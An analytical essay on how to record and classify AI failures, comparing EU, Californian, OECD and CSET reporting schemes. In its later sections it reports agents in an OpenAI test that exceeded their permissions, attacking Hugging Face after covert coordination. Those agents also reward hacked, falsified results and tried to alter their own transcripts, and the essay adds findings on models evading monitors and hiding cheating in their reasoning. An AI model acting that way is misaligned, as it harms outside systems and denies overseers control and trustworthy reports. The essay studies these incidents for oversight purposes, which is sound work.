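The European Commission published its template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), as a draft in September 2025. Some of its fields, such as serial number, batch number and firmware version, suit a physical product better than software. "Model" appears next to "catalogue number", so it presumably means the product's model, but a reporter could easily enter the name of a language model. The detection field is for a date and time, but the specified format has no room for the time, which is awkward when a deadline is two days.

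The template also has a field for the number of *users* affected. If a hiring system ranks women too low, it harms the applicants, but its users are the recruiters. The internal record should count both groups.

The Commission published a second template, for general-purpose models, on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains that the template's fields follow the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code requires signatories to describe the chain of events in their first report and provide a root cause analysis by the last. Sidhu and colleagues seem to have confused the two templates, because they attribute the fields for batch numbers and firmware to this one when those fields are in the template for high-risk systems.

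SB 53 requires much less: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain statement describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Two non-binding proposals go further. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues report that these emphasise how people used the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. CSET's proposal, by Dixon and Frase (2025), has five components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. It would make reporting mandatory for near misses too.

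| Internal field | EU, high-risk | EU, general-purpose | California | OECD and CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end, detection, awareness | Start and end | Date of incident | Yes, but details vary |
| System and version | Product, software and firmware | Model involved | No separate field | Use and autonomy (OECD); system and model cards (CSET) |
| Prompt, documents, tools | No separate field | Inputs, by the final report | No | Interacting systems (OECD) |
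| Failure mode | Free text | Free text | Free text | Type of incident (CSET) |
| Harm | Class of harm, number of users | Harm and victims | Only as a reason for reporting | Kind, severity and groups affected |
| Likely cause | Free text | Chain of events | No | Categories |
| Established cause | Free text, final report | Root cause analysis | No | Categories |
| Corrective action | Yes | Yes | No | Whether the harm can be remedied (CSET) |
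| Exposure | No | No | No | Frequency only (CSET) |
| Loss of function | No | No | No | No |
| Evidence grade for each cause | No | No | No | No |
| Causes ruled out | No | No | No | No |
| Whether the repair worked in use | No | No | No | No |

None of the forms has a field for the last four rows. The three legal forms also omit exposure, so an authority can't use those reports to compare failure rates. Asking for exposure in every report would add work while providers are dealing with a failure, so it might be better for them to submit usage figures separately, perhaps once a quarter. An operator that designed its database around the official forms would lack most of the data it needs to calculate failure rates and check repairs.

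### Early causes and final causes

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The Commission's draft template has separate types for initial, follow-up and final reports. Early reports contain preliminary results, the first corrective actions and plans for further investigation. The final report contains the provider's evaluation of possible root causes. For general-purpose models, the code of practice requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

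Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2028 that its hiring system has ranked women below equally qualified men. It has until 16 March to report. On 10 March its engineers suspect unbalanced training data, so the developer names that as the likely cause in its first report and grades it "inferred" in its internal record. In May an experiment shows that the difference disappears when the system ignores career gaps. In the final report, the developer names the treatment of career gaps as the cause, and it grades this cause "tested" in the internal record.

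The record should keep both causes with their dates and grades, along with an exact copy of each report sent. If someone overwrote the March entry, the developer would seem to have known the answer two months before it acted. The old entries are also useful for research. If investigations overturned the likely cause in 30 of 100 closed cases, analysts would know not to rely on causes from first reports alone.

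In one type of final report, the provider explains why an incident turned out not to be reportable. Analysts should exclude these reports from counts of serious incidents but keep them in the database, because they show where providers set the threshold for reporting.

Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the system as part of an investigation before informing the authorities, if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Removing an old page and asking the question again, as the shop's engineer did, could be such a change. A provider should save the full configuration first and experiment on a copy. The rule is about investigations, so it doesn't obviously prevent a provider from switching off a dangerous system at once.

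### Categories or open text

The draft high-risk template has one text box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely causality. A box like this suits an official who reads each report and may be seeing a new kind of failure, but it is much less useful to someone comparing a thousand reports. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers.

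Categories can remind a reporter to consider staffing as well as software, but they also make it easy to choose a cause too early. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose a list for telecoms and energy that includes "predictive maintenance failure" as a type of incident and "predictive maintenance error" as a cause. A reporter who selected both would record much the same thing twice and explain very little.

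Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that combines the two approaches. Reporters first describe what the system did, without causal explanations. Later they describe the suspected factors and tick any of nine boxes, one of which is "unknown". This order is sensible because a reporter who has already ticked "model issue" may write an account that fits it. However, the boxes overlap, so the shop's unassigned job could go under "organisational context" or "governance or policy gaps".

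An internal record should store the observed behaviour, the effects and the likely cause as three separate texts, each with its own codes, because software can join them for the Commission's single box but can't reliably separate a combined text.

### Identifiers and versions

Public databases have few fields in common. Agarwal and Nene compare the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC with their own schema, which has 26 fields apart from the submitter's details. Only five of these appear in both databases: an identifier, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Neither database has the application's version, the severity or the cause. The comparison somewhat understates what the AI Incident Database contains, because it leaves out the optional taxonomies and wrongly shows no links to news reports. Even so, a program that merged the two databases could match little more than names and dates.

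Stable identifiers would help prevent incidents from being counted twice. The Replit deletion is Incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database and has a separate entry at the OECD, so anyone who combines the two sources could count it as two incidents. Official reports can also be duplicated, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report to the authority of each country where the incident occurred, and each authority may assign its own reference number. The operator's record should therefore have one permanent number and list all the outside numbers.

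Every code also needs the name and version of its taxonomy. If a new version divides "false statement" by subject, nobody can place an old record in a subcategory without rereading it. The change log should record whether each old category stayed the same, merged with another or split, so that software can convert old records where possible and leave the rest under the parent category.

Legal categories also need versions because the law changes. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built the vocabularies in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* while the AI Act went through seven published texts between 2021 and 2024, and the Omnibus has since changed the Act again. A record should store the facts that determine whether an incident is reportable, as well as the conclusion, so that someone can apply a new definition to old cases.

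### Machine-readable formats

Two organisations can exchange records automatically if they share a format. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) publishes a schema in JSON, a text format that stores values in named fields. Software can use such a schema to reject a record with a missing date or an unlisted code. Golpayegani and colleagues consider this an advantage over the other incident taxonomies they review. AVID's taxonomy sorts problems under security, ethics and performance. The database held only about 40 vulnerabilities when Agarwal and Nene reviewed it, and it mostly describes weaknesses rather than individual failures.

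Unlike a list of fields, an *ontology* also defines how things relate to each other. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) links a source of risk to the risk, its consequence and its impact. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies categories for each. For the shop, the links would run from the old page to the false answer and on to the customer's loss. A program could then find every loss that began with an outdated document, even in databases that name their fields differently. AIRO and VAIR are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the web standards body W3C maintains. A company that already uses that vocabulary for privacy records can describe its AI systems in the same terms.

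AIRO and VAIR describe what might go wrong, so someone who used AIRO to record actual failures would have to add fields for the date, the evidence and the number of people affected. Golpayegani and colleagues list articles on risk management, documentation and registration as their main legal sources, but not Article 73. Their work also leaves out general-purpose models.

A JSON file with written definitions is probably enough for most operators to start with. They can link their codes to an ontology later, when somebody wants to exchange data with them. Neither format ensures that people use a code in the same way, so two files that use "end date" differently will both pass every automatic check.

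### Confidentiality and liability

Companies are often most reluctant to share the details that best explain a failure. Ezell and colleagues point out that public AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and so usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Prompts and logs can also contain customers' data or show an attacker how to repeat the failure. A candid account of the cause may help someone suing the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the account short.

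To reduce that fear, the Commission's draft template states that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or that it caused or contributed to the incident. This may encourage companies to report early, but it probably can't stop a court from considering the report's contents. California goes further by exempting reports under SB 53 from its public records law. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information. This protects developers, but outsiders won't be able to check individual cases.

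The oil companies in OREDA avoid much of this problem by pooling their records anonymously. OREDA's directors work for the member companies, so the rules they set also apply to their own employers' records. Major equipment suppliers can join as associate members and use the data to improve their products. Members give up some secrecy but learn from far more failures than they could observe alone.

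A shared pool of AI failure records could work similarly if it removed the operator's name but kept the model and version. Two hundred shops could then discover that the same update had affected them all, without any of them having to admit publicly that its chatbot had misled customers. Suppliers would be harder to persuade, because a few companies supply many of the models and the records would identify them. Making suppliers members might help, as it did in OREDA, but they shouldn't be able to veto records about their own products.

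Anonymising AI records is also harder than anonymising pump records. A transcript may identify a customer through an order, a date or a turn of phrase. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. It seems safer for the operator to share the codes, the configuration and a short account checked for personal details, and to keep the full logs for investigators. The operator can state in the shared record which logs exist and how long it will keep them.

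Pooling anonymised records doesn't suit every case. A customer who wants compensation, or a regulator who has to stop a dangerous product, needs to know which company was responsible. An anonymised record of the Air Canada case, for example, would have left out the airline's name.

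## AI failures that resist standard classification

Even an honest operator with complete logs will encounter failures for which a field in the record has no correct entry, or has several. For example, a failure may have no date, or no component that failed. Older industries have already faced most of these problems, and some of their remedies still work.

### Disputed functions

OpenAI treated GPT-4o's flattery as a fault, but some users probably liked it. Ezell and colleagues warn that people may rate agreeable answers above correct ones, and OpenAI suspected that better use of user feedback was one of the changes that contributed to the flattery. A coder can't assign a failure mode to a flattering answer until someone decides whether to judge it by the developer's standard or the user's.

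Pump buyers and makers avoid most such disputes by agreeing on a figure, such as a minimum pressure, before the sale. Some AI functions can be specified this way too. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for a three-sentence summary, which anyone can check, with a request for a concise one, which is open to interpretation. An instruction to encourage users without flattering them is just as vague.

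When people disagree about whether an AI output is a failure, the best available remedy is to record the standard used, who applied it and who disagreed. Suppose an operator's reviewers find 60 of 100 answers too flattering, but users object to only 20 of those 60. The database can count 60 failures under the operator's standard and mark 40 of them as disputed. An outsider can then recount the failures under a different standard, although the disagreement remains and an operator may still choose a standard that suits it.

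### Failures without a date

Paul and Nandy found silent degradation in 51% of their 150 incidents, meaning that the outputs were wrong but passed every health check. Some of these declines probably had no specific start date, unlike a failure caused by rebuilding a search index incorrectly. Eleven incidents involved a shift between users' queries and the stored documents, which may have grown week by week as people asked about new things.

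When a system's performance declines gradually, the date of failure depends on a threshold. Suppose a system's F1 score starts at 0.82 and falls by 0.01 a week. If the operator counts any score below 0.75 as a failure, the failure begins in week 8, but with a threshold of 0.70 it begins in week 13. The operator should set the threshold before seeing the scores, so that it can't pick the date that makes its detection look fastest.

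Mechanical engineers also find it hard to date some failures, such as a bearing that wears gradually or a valve that passes a test in March and fails one in April. As with those failures, recording the earliest and latest possible dates is enough for an AI system, provided someone tests it regularly.

Continuous checks can catch some of these failures. Paul and Nandy placed one between the search step and the model to test whether the average similarity between documents and query stayed above 0.62. At the company whose search failed unnoticed for nine days, the average had dropped from 0.78 to 0.41, so this check would have detected the failure at once. Checks of this type caught 73% of silent degradation in experiments. But the researchers injected the faults themselves into a single test system, and the right threshold probably changes with each new embedding model.

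### Failures that do not repeat

A yes-or-no field for whether an investigator reproduced the failure works for a cracked pump casing but poorly for a language model, which can answer the same question wrongly once and correctly the next time. Pan and colleagues include stability in the required function, meaning that when a system claims to be certain, independent repetitions should not contradict each other.

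Agents vary in what they do as well as in how they answer. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other agents in the same test read messages about the attack and declined to join, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About nine in ten of the agents with access to those messages ran on one research model, so the difference probably didn't come from the model alone. The question of whether "the model" attacks other companies therefore has no yes-or-no answer.

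Engineers are familiar with intermittent faults, such as a loose connector that fails in a moving car but works on the bench. For AI, the best replacement for the yes-or-no field is the number of failures and the number of attempts. Pan and colleagues also recommend "all-of-k" reporting, in which a system presumably passes a task only if it succeeds in all k attempts. This standard is demanding, because a system with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts when k is eight.

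Repeating a run helps less when the agent affects its surroundings. To repeat one agent's part in the Hugging Face attack, an investigator would have to restore the messages that other agents had left for it, and perhaps the other agents too. If nobody could repeat a failure, the coder should keep the record and enter "not repeated in 50 attempts", because deleting it would remove the rare failures that the database is meant to collect.

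### Working components, shared models and new versions

The field for the failed component has no obvious entry if every component worked. Paul and Nandy describe every component as working during their eleven-day failure, although 40% of the top search results were irrelevant. But whether the search worked depends on its specification. If the operator had required it to return relevant documents, and not just documents, it would have failed.

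Nuclear engineers have faced this problem with digital controls. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that traditional methods such as FMEA don't fully suit failures that arise from interactions between parts of a digital system, or between the system and the process it controls. The paper's own method distinguishes defective software from software that receives misleading or inadequate input. AI failure records can make the same distinction. The model in the shop's chatbot restated the page correctly, so its failure would be recorded as "misleading input".

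A coder can test the claim that every component worked by rerunning each one on its saved input and comparing the output with its specification. If all of them pass, the correct entry is the interface between two components. This test is sound for a search step or a payment tool but weaker for the language model, which seldom has a specification precise enough to determine whether an output passes.

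When several AI systems share a model, it is hard to define the unit that failed and measure its exposure. Nuclear databases use coupling factors to link failures that share a cause. In a *bounding assessment*, proposed by the Nuclear Energy Institute, engineers assume that a software fault disables the entire digital system and calculate how much the risk of damage to the reactor core rises. Bao and colleagues object that this pessimistic assumption hides some of the safety that digital systems add.

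For AI, the pessimism may be an advantage, because nobody has a good estimate of how often a shared model fails everywhere at once. A hospital could assume that every product built on one supplier's model gives wrong answers on the same day, then list the tasks it would have no other way to do. The exposed population is harder to count for AI than for a plant's pumps, because a shop doesn't know who else uses its chatbot's model. The same fault can also appear as different failure modes. If an update makes a model worse at comparing dates, a shop's chatbot may misstate a refund rule while a clinic's assistant books an appointment on the wrong day.

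Changes after release mainly affect the version field. In September 2024, Anthropic changed the standing instructions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that it would no longer describe news from after its training as unverified or rumour. Ezell and colleagues add that a developer's standing instructions may apply only in its own app, not to companies that connect to the model directly. Two users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have had different configurations on the same day.

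A configuration number, like a version number in older software, identifies which version of the system failed only if the supplier announces its changes. A partial remedy for unannounced changes is to ask the system the same hundred questions every day. A sudden change in the answers shows roughly when the update happened, but not what the supplier changed.

### Misuse and thinly spread harm

When someone deliberately misuses an AI system, it can be unclear whether the system failed. Ezell and colleagues mention research in which agents complied with malicious users' requests for deceptive emails. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's reporting criteria include intentional misuse as a category of cause. That category is enough for an incident database, but a failure record also has to show whether the system broke a rule.

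If the operator's rules forbid instructions for making a weapon, a system that supplies them has produced "forbidden content", whoever asked. A message begging a relative for money is harder to classify, because the text is the same whether the user is a family member or a swindler, and the system may have had no evidence either way. The record should therefore include both the user's purpose and what the system could have known about it. Lock makers rate locks by the attacks they should resist, which helps them decide whether a lock failed in a burglary. That approach works for AI when a rule concerns content, but much less well when it concerns the user's purpose.

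Harm spread thinly across many people is hardest to record when nobody can tell whom it affected, because the individual losses can't be added up. Flattery is a plausible example. Suppose a chatbot's flattering advice raises the number of users who make a bad investment from 100 to 101 in every 10,000. Among five million users, that would mean 500 bad investments on top of the 50,000 that would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell which ones the flattery caused.

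The investors in this example wouldn't know that the chatbot had affected them, so they wouldn't report it, although Sidhu and colleagues expect reports from affected people to reveal diffuse effects that companies may miss. Epidemiologists had the same difficulty with air pollution, which raises the death rate but isn't listed on death certificates. They measured its effect by comparing populations. An AI operator can make a similar comparison by giving randomly chosen users a less flattering version of the chatbot. The result needs its own record because it doesn't belong to any single failure. Comparison becomes harder once nearly everyone uses the same model, because no unaffected group remains.

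### Neither malfunction nor misuse

The Hugging Face attack is hard to classify for several of these reasons, and also because the agents did not follow their instructions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had reduced the usual safeguards and intended to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. The instructions allowed the agents to attack only a specified test program, in a specified way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

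This attack is hard to classify as a malfunction, which suggests that something stopped working, because the agents found and used weaknesses that their developers had missed. "Misuse" also fits poorly, because it suggests a person with bad intentions, and nobody had asked for the attack. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes experts who disagree about whether the AI acted on its own. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET said that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI had carried out the attack by itself.

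Cools seems right about the safeguards, which belong among the causes. His claim that the system followed the instructions now looks wrong, but he made it in July, before METR published its account of them. Shea-Blymyer's description of the attack is accurate, but it could lead someone coding the incident to omit the people who designed the test.

"Forbidden action" is the best failure mode for the attack because it avoids both words and only requires the coder to show that an action broke a rule or exceeded a permission. It is less clear whether the exchange of messages was forbidden, because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate on some tasks and the instructions METR describes concerned the method of attack, not contact between agents. Unless the full prompt contains a rule against such contact, the coder has to rely on the permissions instead. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained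 falsified results, which need a separate record as "false report of own work". METR describes the falsifications it found as small experiments that were easy to spot.

Legal definitions raise the same problem. California's SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this test to elicit attacks on software, so the exemption might not apply. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the METR findings, reports that the agents mostly tried to mislead the program that scored the test and seldom seemed to aim at deceiving people. Lawyers would have to decide whether misleading that program counts as deceiving the developer. The record should state whom or what each false entry could have misled.

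### One failure or seven hundred?

Each way of counting the incident gives a true number and leaves something out:

| Unit | Count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 | How many agents took part |
| Model | 2 | One research model accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Agent that joined the attack | About 700 | They acted on one another's messages |
| Agent that used the message channel | About 1,200 | Some of them refused to attack |

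The choice of exposure matters even more. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total, but 58% of the agents that used the channel. Neither figure is a failure rate in the usual sense, because the failures weren't independent. The usual formula would give a margin of error of only about 6% either way for 700 failures, but if the first agent had never opened the channel, the number of attackers might have been close to zero.

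The incident was partly a common-cause failure, since most of the agents shared a model and a test, and partly a cascade. One agent, for example, wrote that it should not harm real systems, but continued after another agent sent it a go-ahead. A schema for agents therefore needs a field that records who or what issued each instruction, so an analyst can distinguish an operator's order from another agent's message.

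Under the counting rule for an operator's own records, the operator would create one record for each failure mode of each model and enter the number of agents as a count. A parent record for the campaign could link these records. Hugging Face would also keep a record, with its own platform as the failed system.

The start date is also uncertain. METR dates the beginning of the attack to 11 July and the main message channel to 8 July, but OpenAI found an agent's note to other agents from 12 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that agents used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face as early as 13 May, apparently without breaking in. OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, so the incident lasted either eight days or more than two months, depending on the start date.

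OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service in early July, which erased the agents' messages. But the people in charge didn't yet understand what the messages meant, and agents soon opened a new channel. Under the rule that a record stays open until somebody repairs the fault, the two periods belong in one record, and the first repair counts as "ineffective". A coder could still separate them if the agents in May ran on a different model.

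Hugging Face had to record the event before it knew which system was responsible. On 16 July, it announced an attack by an autonomous agent of unknown origin, which it had already reported to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Hugging Face could reasonably have entered "deliberate act" as the cause at first and later marked that entry as replaced.

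### Which cause?

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident. The agents sought high scores by unintended means (*reward hacking*), persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation, and adopted one another's goals. These patterns mostly describe what the agents did, so they are closer to mechanisms than to causes, and "reward hacking" is as poor a root cause as "hallucination".

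OpenAI's report also contains evidence about earlier causes. The grades below assume the coder can inspect OpenAI's data. A coder without that access would have to enter "reported" for most of them.

| Candidate cause | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tasks and no safe way to give up | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Inferred |
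| Safeguards missing from the test | In a later test, the public product's software and instructions could make such behaviour over 100 times rarer | Tested, but with two changes at once |
| Training that rewarded agents for probing their surroundings | Such probing increased during one training run | Inferred |
| A shared service in which agents could leave messages | The messages themselves | Traced |
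| Early warnings that didn't reach the right people | A team had seen similar activity in late May | Reported |

The 198 unsolved tasks in the first row were only 22% of the test's 898 tasks. METR gives a higher figure for the broken tasks. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40%, or at least 269, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Both figures can be right if OpenAI's models had earlier reached some correct answers in unintended ways, in which case the number of unsolved tasks understates the number of broken ones.

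OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and that information wasn't available in July. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers hadn't studied.

Accounts of the agents' aim have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, METR concluded that most seemed to be trying to find out how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, mentions both aims but calls the search for solutions a primary driver. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's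 version of the program did not check this. A coder should enter the aim as "inferred", because the evidence for it comes from the agents' own words.

METR has proposed questions for future investigations. According to The Decoder, they include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. METR's own investigation covered neither question, so OpenAI is the only source on the causes in training.

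### What an agent's own account is worth

An agent can leave three types of evidence: the actions in its logs, the reasoning it writes while it works (its *chain of thought*), and any explanation it gives afterwards. The Replit case showed how unreliable a later explanation can be. Written reasoning is usually better evidence because it comes before the action, and METR's account of the Hugging Face incident depends heavily on about 1,300 transcripts that contain such reasoning.

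Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of a failure. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for writing about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. Developers who use training to remove bad reasoning from transcripts may therefore lose a sign of the misconduct without stopping it.

Newer models can also be harder to monitor than older ones. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The card reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning. In separate tests, OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors, though largely when testers told them to. It saw no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary text.

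The absence of incriminating reasoning in a transcript is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model missed the rule it broke. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the model recognised the rule or missed it. If a model that recognises a rule mentions it 90% of the time, a transcript that doesn't mention the rule leaves a 9% chance that the model recognised it. If it mentions the rule only half the time, the chance is 33%. An analyst therefore shouldn't compare "rule recognised but broken" across model versions without knowing how often each version mentions the rules it recognises.

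Counting a model's actions avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its reasons. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. However, OpenAI was testing its own models on one type of task. It has also been training its newer models to stop safely when a task is impossible, so Astra may do less well in situations that look different.

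Action logs are less reliable if the agent can alter them. Agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to alter the original transcripts. METR saw no successful attempt but could not rule one out. Operators should therefore store logs where the agent can't reach them, and the record should state whether they did.

Many transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that these analyst agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face program without making clear that the change was malicious and its accompanying description misleading. A follow-up analyst agent suggested that the change might be less worrying because other agents had approved it. METR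 saw no outright lies but could not rule them out. It would be safer to use a model from another supplier and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

### How much of this is new?

A sceptic can argue that failure records need few new fields for AI, because software has caused nearly all of these problems before. Programs fail through design faults rather than wear, and identical copies fail together. Engineers have also dealt with vague specifications, intermittent faults, hidden failures and sabotage. Many failures of AI products are also ordinary software failures. In one study that Paul and Nandy cite, 45.7% of the 705 failures that users of three families of language models reported came from the environment or infrastructure rather than the model. In another study they cite, 60% of 156 serious incidents in AI services came from the software that runs the models.

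These figures support the sceptic, though probably less than they seem to, because crashes are easier to notice than false answers. The precedents are still good enough that a designer should start with the older fields and add a new one only when a real case doesn't fit.

Bao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nuclear engineers still had no agreed method for modelling the reliability of software in digital systems. They propose one method for cases with little data and another for cases with plenty, and their case study found a very low probability of failure from shared software faults. But their search for defects in design or implementation assumes that somebody can compare the program with a design. A language model has no design that specifies the correct value of each of its billions of parameters.

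The sceptical case is weakest on evidence and on the spread of failures. An AI agent may write some of the records used to investigate it and may try to persuade other agents to join it, which a pump or a faulty reactor program doesn't do. Computer worms also spread between machines, but an analyst can predict a worm's behaviour by reading its code. The closest precedent for the Hugging Face incident may be an inquiry into human misconduct, where investigators are used to unreliable witnesses and to people who persuade each other to take part. However, reliability databases record equipment failures and human errors in separate fields, and an agent that breaks its instructions has features of both.

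Nuclear regulators expect plants to show that a fault in shared software can't defeat every layer of protection. The same principle could apply to investigations of AI agents. If one model performs the task, monitors the work and analyses the logs, a single fault may both cause a failure and keep it out of the record.
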